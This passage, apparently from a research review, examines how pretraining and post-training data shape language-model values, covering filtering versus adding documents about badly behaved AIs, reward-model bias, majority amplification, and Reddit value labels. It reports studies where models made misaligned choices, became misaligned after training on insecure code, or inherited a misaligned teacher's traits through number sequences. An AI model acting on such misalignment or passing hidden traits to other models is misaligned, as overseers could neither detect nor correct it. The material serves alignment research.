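| Both | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 50.8 | 40.1 |

Removing text reduced misaligned choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more. Once the good examples had been added, also removing text improved results by only 5 percentage points on the first set and 2 on the second. The researchers call these gains marginal and not worth the trouble of filtering. The gains are small in percentage points, but on the first set the remaining misaligned choices fell by more than half. After post-training, the difference mostly disappeared.

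However, the comparison favoured adding documents over removing them. The added documents were made for the experiment, with about 2,800 for each question in the first set. The second set guards against simple memorisation, but its questions have the same format and are about similar dangers. The removal was cruder. The blocklist deleted any document that contained a word like "robot" together with a word like "dangerous", such as a safety warning about a robot lawnmower. It also removed neutral and favourable accounts of AI along with the hostile ones. A more precise filter might have done better.

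The effect also depended on the kind of text added. In a separate test, the researchers added fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This had much less effect than the purpose-written documents. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and a small model may not learn much from a pleasant character about whether to deceive its developers. Adding ordinary forum posts by an under-represented group might also change a model less than a developer hoped, because most of the posts would not be about the questions on which the developer wanted the model to change.

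Tice and colleagues suggest that adding documents worked better than filtering partly because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. The model learns both what the bad option is and how to respond to it. The filtered corpus contained almost nothing about AI, and the model trained on it gave answers closer to random on personality tests. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI would behave. Similarly, removing a point of view from a corpus may keep a model from learning the argument without shifting it toward the other side.

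They trained only one model for each corpus, at a cost of about $35,000 each, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The large drop from adding good examples is much less likely to be chance, because it appeared on both sets of questions and at every stage of training they tested. However, the models with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average in tests of general ability.

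### Whether large models need filters at all

Removing text also loses whatever else a model could have learned from it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that this loss can eventually outweigh the benefit. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping about half of the text in the loosest and 2.1 percent in the strictest. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured how well the models predicted other text, most of it cleaner than the raw web.

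The smallest models did better with filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions if they were trained long enough. One of the filters removed everything that didn't look like English, so text in other languages apparently helped large models predict English.

The researchers then shuffled the words of extra web pages into random order and added these pages to the sample. Small models did worse, but with enough training the larger ones did better than they had without the shuffled pages. A shuffled sentence about Paris still contains "France" and "capital", so a large model can learn something from it. Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model has enough capacity to process bad text separately, while in a small model it interferes with everything else.

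These results don't mean that developers can stop filtering now, because the computation needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. With a billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. For a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake text from one of the standard filters at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far, and they cite a forecast of runs of 10^29 operations by 2030. The estimate is an extrapolation from samples at most 1/24,000 the size of the full collection.

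Their result also concerns prediction and general ability rather than values. A large model can learn to ignore the text that a spam filter would remove. But removing a community's opinions changes how often each answer to a question appears in the corpus, and more computation doesn't undo that.

Mohri and colleagues expect problems when a corpus often contains the wrong answer to a question, such as Copenhagen for the capital of France. They searched Common Crawl for text about exam questions in subjects such as astronomy and world religions, and found at least ten times as many documents that supported the correct answer as contradicted it. Political and moral questions have no such agreed answer, and we should expect communities with different values to write documents that contradict each other.

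Tice and colleagues removed a topic, and Mohri and colleagues removed text that looked foreign, repetitive or badly written. Neither group tested removing communities because of their values. The closest evidence on communities comes from Jiang and Feng, who each added partisan text at the end of training, where it has the most influence. A developer who dropped a few hundred subreddits from a corpus of trillions of tokens should expect a much smaller change in the model's answers, perhaps too small to measure with a questionnaire.

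## What later training keeps, amplifies and overrides

Most people use a model only after post-training, which gives its developer another chance to change the opinions it learned from the corpus. If post-training completely replaced those opinions, it would hardly matter which communities' text went into pretraining.

The mathematics of later training gives a reason to expect some values from pretraining to survive. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, developers reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from where it started. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β sets how much rewards count, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

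Suppose the rewards multiply the odds of a friendly post about homeowners' associations by 7.4. A base model that learned from both forums writes hostile posts 83 percent of the time, and this training lowers that to 40 percent. A base model that never saw the board members' forum goes from 90 percent to 55. The same rewards therefore widen the gap between the two models from 7 to 15 percentage points. If the rewards were much stronger and multiplied the odds by 148, the models would end at 3 and 6 percent, which would hide most of the gap.

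### Reward models differ with their base model

The example assumes that both models receive the same rewards, but the rewards can depend on a base model too. A reward model is a program that scores answers during post-training. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

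Researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Some of them had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love".

To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used psychologists' word lists for agency (such as success, skills and capability) and communion (such as love, friends and relationships). Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the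 ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included 5 communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models give these words before any post-training, so it probably did not come from the preference data. It may not come from the choice of text either, because Llama and Gemma differ in size, design and training procedure as well as in their corpora, and neither developer has published its corpus. The study is good evidence that something from pretraining persists, but it can't show that a particular community's writing is responsible.

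Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings, to see how much preference data it would take to remove the difference. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data left a smaller gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs mostly closed it, a number that a large developer can obtain. But a reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based models differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

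These tests cover one contrast between values, measured with one-word answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven other reward models with the American groups in OpinionQA. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the South who had less formal education. This is odd because assistants' answers usually look more like those of liberal graduates. The result might be partly because this kind of score, as described earlier, is biased towards a match between any two sets of evenly spread answers.

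### How training on opinions exaggerates a majority

Post-training text also contains opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tested the effect of varying their balance. The researchers took OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most popular answers differ, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans and others that divide people by education or religion. They reworded each training question 25 times and built eleven sets of training text, in which the share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

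They then trained three base models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. One stopped there. The other four added one or both of two further methods, in either order:

- DPO (direct preference optimization), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one
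- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers and learns from the differences between their rewards

The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. If *p* is the first group's share of the training examples, the amplification score measures how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than *p* is. It equals agreement minus *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* minus agreement when *p* is below 0.5.

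Suppose 70 percent of the training examples give the Democratic answer. After training on them, the model gives the Democratic answer to 88 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 10, and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score leaves out the 2 other answers, so it is 88/98, or 0.90. Its amplification score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

All three models amplified the majority's opinions on questions the training text covered. The average amplification ranged from 0.055 to 0.142, depending on the model and whether the groups differed in party, education or religion. On questions the text did not cover, the models still moved towards the majority, but usually by less than expected from the mixture. Diluting the opinions with general task data did not stop the amplification.

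Software that always picks the likeliest answer exaggerates any majority, as in the homeowners' example, and this explains some of the amplification. But the same pattern appeared in the full probabilities, so it can't be the whole explanation. The two sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the majority least. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the mixture. Reasoning therefore prevented most of the exaggeration, but the models still learned to favour whichever group had supplied more of the text.

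The study couldn't measure opinions from pretraining, so it can't compare them with these effects. Before post-training, its three models chose the first option listed for at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set, whatever the question was. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) gave models dilemmas in which two social roles conflict and sorted their reasoning by Schwartz value. The OLMo 2 base model favoured universalism in 84 percent of dilemmas about society and also showed a fairly strong preference for conformity. Post-training changed this profile drastically, and models with more of it tended to converge on benevolence, security and universalism. This change is harder to interpret because OLMo 2 was also one of the three models that nearly always chose the first option. Post-training may have replaced the values learned from the corpus, or the base model may not yet have learned to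 answer such questions properly.

### Which methods can undo a preference

A developer who discovers a political lean in a model can try to correct it by training the model further on a balanced set of opinions. Whether this works depends on the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* made eleven versions of a Llama model, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5.

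A second round of supervised fine-tuning did this for all eleven, with a final mixture of between 40 and 60 percent Democratic answers. With DPO, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the strongly partisan versions reached 0.5 only when a clear majority of the opinions came from the other side. Some sequences that included GRPO couldn't bring certain versions back to 0.5 with any mixture.

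How GRPO works may explain this. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer 99 percent of the time, and GRPO samples eight answers to a question. All eight will be the same 92 percent of the time, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. The more one-sided a model is, the less often it produces the answer that training is supposed to encourage. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because it supplies the answer, but it is also one of the methods that amplify a majority most. It will produce a balanced model only if the developer can supply balanced examples.

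A model's score can also conceal its history. The researchers took models that had ended up on the Democratic side and trained them briefly on Republican answers. They counted how many of the models' Democratic answers switched to Republican ones:

| History of the model | After two training stages, % | After three training stages, % |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic from the start | 26 | 28 |
| Republican at first, Democratic later | 37 | 83 |

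The later stages had apparently suppressed the first preference without erasing it, particularly in the models with three stages. That preference came from fine-tuning, but if preferences from pretraining behave the same way, a developer who fine-tunes an open model for an unrelated purpose might bring back opinions that the original developer had suppressed.

### Following 265 values through Olmo 3

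These experiments trained models directly on opinions, but ordinary post-training text is mostly about other things. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, from the MATS research programme, followed a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through its actual post-training, using 43,960 requests that each force a choice between two values. The requests cover 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity", a much more detailed list than Schwartz's.

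For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 example responses, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each of the two values. Another model compared Olmo's response with these examples to judge which value the response favoured more. The researchers treated each request as a match between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which scores values from their wins and losses, much as chess ratings score players. A value with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*).

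The ranking changed most when Olmo learned from example assistant answers and then from preference pairs. It changed little in the final stage of reinforcement learning, probably because a program could check the answers to those tasks, unlike preference pairs. Values related to safety, such as suiting an answer to the user's age, rose when Olmo learned from the example answers, some of which showed how to refuse dangerous requests. These values fell again when it learned from the preference pairs, which nobody had intended.

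Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found a similar loss of safety with the same preference data. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes Olmo, they traced part of it to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. Their method searches a model's internal representations for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. It also revealed that the data would make Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, an effect researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for.

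Refusal makes the rankings difficult to interpret. For some of the 265 values, the example responses that most favour the value are refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy something. If a model learns to refuse more often, all of these values will rise in its ranking together, so a change in one habit will look like dozens of new values. The Claude models' rankings correlated strongly and positively with how much each value depends on refusal, while the correlation was strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

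### Predicting values from the training text

The researchers then tried to predict how the ranking would change, using only the training data and the model before training. For each preference pair, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a text, and subtracted those for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They averaged these differences over the dataset and compared the average with the direction associated with each value. They predicted that the value with the closest match would rise most.

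*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes in Olmo's values during preference training. That seems high for a method that requires no training, but the paper also found that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. The method had probably detected one large change in behaviour rather than hundreds of separate changes in values.

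*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried the approach on more datasets and with a second test, designed so that refusing never expressed a value. Most predictions were still better than chance, but activations worked better for preference pairs, while text embeddings worked better for example answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, regardless of which model will learn from the text. The researchers call their overall results somewhat inconclusive.

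One of the failed predictions matters for anyone who wants to choose text by its labels. In a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that Olmo would become safer. It became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written on its own. The effect of a text therefore also depends on the model's starting point. Similarly, adding posts that are 60 percent hostile would make a model less hostile if it started at 83 percent, but more hostile if it started at 20 percent.

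Another dataset contained ordinary programming requests answered with buggy code. Training Olmo on it lowered some safety-related values. The text embeddings did not predict this because they captured only harmless requests about programming. The activations predicted the changes moderately well, which suggests that the model represented buggy code differently from good code in some way connected with safety.

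One possible explanation is that post-training selects a character. If careless or malicious people write more buggy code, training a model to write it may make such a character more likely to appear elsewhere. Researchers had already found a similar effect when they trained models on insecure code and the models became misaligned on unrelated questions. A value classifier like the one used on Reddit would probably find none of the ten Schwartz values relevant to a page of buggy code. That label could be correct about what the code says and still miss what a model learns from it.

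### Removing the text that seems responsible

Even if a developer could find the texts that express an unwanted trait, removing them might not be enough. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a late pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They picked seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, including leaning liberal, presenting both sides, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example for how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour, removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent, and retrained the model.

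For nearly all the behaviours, filtering worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model produced such phrases just as often after the researchers removed the top 10 percent. It also kept using bold type after they deleted every bold marking from the examples. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce.

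The researchers then trained the model only on coding problems. It still developed the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Rosser and Lee suspect that the checkpoint already contained one or more assistant characters with these traits, and that almost any training on chat-style answers brings them out. If so, the assistant's left lean may not come from the imbalance in Olmo 3's example answers, where left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one.

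That would make the earlier text more important, but not necessarily the text from online communities. The last part of Olmo 3's pretraining already included example conversations and reasoning, so the assistant character may come from that part. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before it, filtering was somewhat more effective. Their fine-tuning was also only a rough imitation of how assistants are normally trained, and only about half of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's.

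The scoring methods work when a trait comes from one clear source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it give misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. A language model then read the examples and picked 6,000 to remove. Its picks included 5,837 of the risky ones, and removing them eliminated the misaligned answers. Bhalla and colleagues, who planted traits in 5 percent of a model's post-training data, found that filtering was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits. Filtering by label is therefore most likely to work on a value found in a distinct, recognisable part of the corpus, and it would be much harder to remove a political lean spread across millions of unremarkable documents.

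### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Text that expresses no opinions is the hardest to label usefully, because it can still pass on the preferences of the model that wrote it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, models trained to favour one group's opinions served as teachers for smaller models. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a common-sense test, an exam-style test or a set of school mathematics problems, and the smaller models were trained on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion about the groups. Yet students of teachers that favoured opposite groups differed in the same direction as their teachers in every reported combination.

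Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations. They originally reported that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model, which suggests that the signal is a pattern specific to that model rather than information any reader could decode.

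Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, one student model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

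Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters, though in a base model about forty times smaller than the one in the wolf experiment. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, corpora and designs, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal:

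| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control, % | Median gain among those students, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, text in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for versions of Pythia. Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference, while OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 percent. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences can also spread between models that process images, though the strength again varied by model and preference.

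Subliminal learning concerns text that models write, and it is strongest when the writer and the learner are nearly identical, so it is not evidence that forum posts about plumbing transmit their writers' politics. But developers now put a good deal of model-written text into their corpora. The Olmo team, for example, had a model turn Reddit posts into multiple-choice questions. A value classifier could label every question correctly and still miss a preference that came from the model that wrote them. Nobody has shown that a model would pick up such a preference when the text is part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, since the students in these experiments learned from little except their teachers' output.

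## Labelling Reddit communities by value

Developers would need communities to be labelled before they could choose them by their values. Borenstein and colleagues labelled 11,616 subreddits, using posts and comments from January to August 2022, and released the results for other researchers.

The dataset by Borenstein and colleagues contains 8,888,535 posts and comments, or about 558 million words. Half of the posts and comments are at most 26 words long, so a label often depends on a sentence or two. One online version of the paper gives the total as six million posts in its abstract and nine million posts and comments in its main text. The six million probably comes from an earlier version of the dataset, which covered about 10,000 subreddits. When Borenstein and colleagues published the paper in 2025, they changed the abstract to "over nine million", which rounds up slightly.

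### From single posts to a community's profile

The relevance classifier, which estimates whether a text concerns a value, is a version of DeBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The researchers trained it on two collections of hand-labelled text, ValueNet and ValueArg. ValueNet records whether a text is for or against a value, but ValueArg records only whether the value is present, so the researchers merged "for" and "against" into a single label. They trained a separate stance classifier to distinguish the two, using the ValueNet texts that people had labelled as for or against.

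A subreddit's profile is an average over its posts and comments. Its relevance to a value is the mean relevance of all of them, and its stance on that value is the mean stance of only those with relevance above 0.5.

Suppose a subreddit has five posts, with relevance to tradition of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average relevance is 0.54. The three posts above 0.5 have stances of −0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, which average −0.3. This community often discusses tradition and, on the whole, opposes it.

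The two averages can depend on very different amounts of text. If only five of a subreddit's 1,000 posts had relevance above 0.5, its stance would depend on those five. This might explain why five of the ten subreddits with the most positive stance towards benevolence are about software tools, such as r/freebsd and r/Terraform. Perhaps few people there write about caring for others, and those who do are mostly thanking someone for help. A developer who ranked communities by stance alone, hoping to make a model kinder, could end up adding a lot of technical text about software.

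### Whose posts the sample includes

Borenstein and colleagues left out posts and comments that had fewer than ten words, had fewer than ten upvotes, or weren't in English. They also left out subreddits that were marked as adult, had fewer than 5,000 subscribers, or had fewer than 250 suitable items. They took a random sample of 1,000 items from each large subreddit.

The ten-upvote minimum was meant to exclude low-quality text, but it can also make a community look more united than it is. Suppose members of a homeowners' forum write 700 hostile comments and 300 friendly ones. If 20 percent of the hostile comments and 5 percent of the friendly ones get ten upvotes, the sample has 140 hostile comments and 15 friendly ones. The forum's profile would then be based on text that is about 90 percent hostile, although only 70 percent of all its comments are. In a small forum, even popular comments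 may never get ten upvotes.

The limit of 1,000 items keeps a huge subreddit from dominating the dataset, which makes sense for comparing communities. But it means the dataset doesn't show how common each value is on Reddit as a whole. To find that out, a developer would have to weight each profile by how much the community writes and how much of that text gets through the filters.

The list of subreddits most relevant to security also depends on when the sample was taken. Ten of the top 30 have Ukraine in their names, and a sample from 2019, before Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, would surely have produced a different list.

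### What the labels found

Many of the results are unsurprising. r/resumes and r/startups rank high on achievement, and r/conservation ranks high on universalism. Debate forums such as r/Abortiondebate have the highest relevance to all ten values combined, while r/crystalgrowing and r/whatsthisfish have some of the lowest. The homeowners' forums r/HOA and r/fuckHOA are both among the 30 subreddits with the highest relevance to conformity.

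The list for tradition starts with r/religion, but at least seven of its 30 subreddits are for atheists, agnostics or people who have left a religion. Both r/religion and r/atheism have a negative stance towards tradition. Narrower religious communities, such as r/lds, r/Bible and r/OrthodoxChristianity, have the most positive stances.

Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart with these labels, as they are in questionnaires. Of the 30 subreddits with the highest relevance to hedonism, 25 are also in the top 30 for stimulation. These 25 include r/cakedecorating, r/Autumn and several where transgender people post photos of themselves. A developer using these labels to reduce hedonism in a corpus would therefore remove some transgender communities, and could hardly avoid reducing stimulation too.

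Adding the stance classifier reversed some conclusions. In an earlier version of the study, which measured only relevance, the researchers concluded that people on r/monarchism value tradition and that r/AbolishTheMonarchy has higher benevolence. The later version, included in Borenstein's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, reports a negative stance towards tradition on r/monarchism and towards benevolence on r/AbolishTheMonarchy. The dataset also changed between versions, but the simplest explanation is that the original classifier couldn't distinguish talking about a value from supporting it.

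The instructions that Borenstein and colleagues wrote for checking the stance classifier suggest a reason for monarchists' strange apparent opposition to tradition. A text counts as negative if it opposes the value or "describes a situation where the value is disregarded or broken". A monarchist who laments the end of an old ceremony could therefore count as negative towards tradition, along with a republican who welcomes its end.

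The classifier's output has the same problem. One person wrote that they had never had a birthday celebration and badly wanted one, and the classifier gave the post a negative stance towards hedonism. r/migraine and r/depression are among the ten subreddits with the most negative stance towards hedonism, although people with migraines presumably don't oppose pleasure. In these cases, the label means that something is missing from the writer's life. A developer who treated it as opposition and dropped the text would remove writing by people who want what the developer hoped to promote.

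### How the researchers checked the labels

A random sample of Reddit posts would contain few examples of any value, so Borenstein and colleagues used the classifier's scores to choose the test posts. They assembled five sets of three posts for each value, 50 sets in total. Each set had one post with a relevance score above 0.8, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one below 0.2. Three of the paper's authors then ranked the posts in each set by how strongly they expressed the value.

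The annotators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with one another, and the classifier's had an average correlation of 0.51 with their combined ranking. Swapping two adjacent texts in a ranking of three gives a correlation of 0.5, so the classifier did about as well as if it had made one such swap every time. This is a modest result because the texts were chosen to have very different scores. Posts near the 0.5 cutoff would be harder to rank, and a small error in their scores decides whether their stance is counted.

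The classifier did better at picking the most relevant of the three texts, scoring 0.87 on a measure that equals 1 when its top choice always matches the annotators'. Choosing at random would score at least a third, because it would be right a third of the time and get partial credit for second place.

To test the stance classifier, two annotators labelled 20 texts per value, all with high relevance scores, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label for each text. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.72 on these labels. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. This score covers only texts that the annotators had judged positive or negative, so it leaves out any text that the relevance classifier had wrongly picked and that had nothing to do with the value. In actual use, such a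 text would still receive a stance and affect the subreddit's average.

Before their discussion, the annotators had moderate overall agreement (kappa of 0.47), but it varied greatly between values. The table also shows how the labels for countries' subreddits correlate with survey results from the same countries.

| Value | Annotators' kappa on stance | Correlation with country surveys |
|---|---|---|
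| Hedonism | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Stimulation | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Tradition | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Conformity | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| Benevolence | 0.57 | −0.31 |
| Achievement | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| Security | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Power | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Self-direction | −0.27 | −0.12 |

The two annotators, who had both helped write the paper, agreed on self-direction less often than chance would predict. Twenty texts are too few for a precise figure, but the annotators could not agree on what counts as supporting or opposing self-direction in a Reddit post, so any finding about a community's stance on it deserves little trust.

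### Comparing the labels with surveys

For the country comparison, the researchers collected up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments for each of 32 countries, in the language its residents were most likely to use. They translated the text into English with Google Translate and labelled it. The average correlation with the surveys was −0.03. With 32 countries, a correlation has to be about 0.35 in either direction to stand out from chance, and the correlations for all ten values were weaker than that.

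Translation errors could explain part of this, but Borenstein and colleagues mainly suspect that Reddit users differ from survey respondents and that people behave differently online. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use online behaviour as a direct substitute for surveys. Adding a country's subreddits to a training corpus is therefore not a reliable way to add the values that most of its people hold.

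The labels did much better on American states. The relevance of tradition in the states' subreddits correlated at 0.55 with a survey of how conservative each state is, and at 0.63 with one of how religious it is. But this comparison used relevance, not stance. People in a religious state may write more about religion because they like it, or because they are atheists who are tired of it. The correlations are decent evidence that the classifier can detect what people are discussing, and weaker evidence that it can detect what they value.

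Borenstein and colleagues also matched each subreddit to the one with the most similar description, and to the one that shared the most users with it. The value profiles of matched subreddits had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random pairs, where 1 means that two profiles have the same proportions. Similar communities do get similar labels, but this check has the same limitation as the previous one, because two forums about the same subject would have similar relevance scores even if one forum's members disagreed with the other's.

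The researchers also compared their results with earlier studies of particular groups, one finding of which was that vegetarians and vegans care more about self-direction than meat-eaters do. In the first version of the study, the labels for r/vegan and r/carnivore didn't fit this finding, and the researchers suggested that people on r/carnivore are unlike ordinary meat-eaters. In the later version, the labels did fit. This match isn't strong support for the labels, because the earlier mismatch was so easily explained away.

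### What averaging can correct

Borenstein acknowledges in the thesis that the classifiers have "high error rates" on Reddit posts, but argues that averaging hundreds of predictions gives a reliable label for the community. Borenstein also thinks Schwartz's theory suits groups better than individuals.

Averaging over a subreddit's posts reduces errors that differ from post to post, much like averaging a model's answers over many wordings of a question. A subreddit's relevance score almost always depends on hundreds of items, so it should be fairly stable. Its stance may depend on only a few, which makes it less reliable.

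Averaging doesn't help if the classifier makes the same mistake on most of a community's posts. For example, r/rust and r/haskell, which are about programming languages, are among the ten subreddits with the most positive stance towards security. Programmers there often praise "safety", meaning that a language prevents certain kinds of bugs. r/Fitness and r/steroids are in the top ten for power, possibly because of posts about physical strength. If the classifier is confusing these meanings, labelling more posts will only make the wrong result look more certain. The next section describes tests of other value classifiers, which give a better idea of how common such errors are.

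### What the authors propose for training data

Borenstein and colleagues make their proposal about training data in only a few sentences near the end of the paper. They note that developers often train language models on text from online communities, and call knowledge of those communities' values "crucial for making informed decisions about incorporating the data". They hope this knowledge will help developers build models that reflect the diverse perspectives within communities and serve the needs of particular communities, possibly including protected ones.

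The study doesn't recommend including or excluding any subreddit, or specify which values a corpus should contain or in what proportions. It gives a developer some information about what is in a community's text. But it didn't involve training a language model on text chosen with the labels, so it provides no evidence on whether choosing text this way would change a model's values. A later section discusses whether developers should choose communities this way at all.

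A developer could start by checking whether the values in a corpus resemble those in the output of a model trained on it. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues describe a method that extracts statements of value from texts and assesses whether other texts agree or conflict with them. It could help here because it can be applied to writing by both people and models. The comparison would still be a correlation, with the same weaknesses as the one between political documents and models' answers, but it would use the same measure for the corpus and the output.

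Borenstein and colleagues also warn that many online communities are safe spaces where vulnerable people share private information. The subreddits with the highest relevance to benevolence include r/emotionalabuse, r/SuicideBereavement and r/survivinginfidelity, because people there write about how those closest to them treat one another. A developer who wanted more text about benevolence would therefore collect some of the most personal writing on the site.

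### What communities upvote

Schwartz's ten values are the researchers' categories, and members of a subreddit might describe what they care about differently. In *Uncovering the Internet’s Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026) tried to infer a community's values from the comments it upvotes. From each of 80 popular subreddits, they took 100 comments from 2016 and 100 from 2022, all with scores in the subreddit's top 5 percent. They gave GPT-4o each comment, the one it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why people had upvoted the comment. Grouping similar keywords gave 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

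The most widespread values were being funny and being relatable. Humour appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in every one except r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o gave the humour label to 42 percent of the 16,000 comments and the relatable label to 48 percent. Humour and relatability are qualities of a good comment rather than goals in life, so these labels are little help in judging whether a community favours tradition or equality.

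Using upvotes to select text affects what kind of text a developer gets. Borenstein and colleagues required at least ten upvotes, which probably gave them more jokes than an ordinary sample of comments would have, and jokes are hard for a stance classifier to label. Kinder comments also don't generally get more upvotes. Goyal and colleagues scored comments for politeness, agreement and support, and looked for subreddits where this score had a statistically significant relationship with upvotes. In 82 percent of those subreddits in 2022, kinder comments were less likely to be highly upvoted.

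Two people checked the labels on 160 of the comments and judged that 77 percent of the values GPT-4o had named were present. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was 0.61. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers left out "relatable", which is largely a matter of taste.

GPT-4o's own preferences also affected the results. It could answer "N/A" if it rated a comment as undeserving of its upvotes, and it did so 135 times, citing offensive or derogatory language in 58 cases and personal attacks in another 25. The communities had upvoted these comments heavily, so the "N/A" answers left out evidence about their values. This affected less than 1 percent of the comments, but the losses would be concentrated in the communities whose values differ most from the model's.

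### What members say they want

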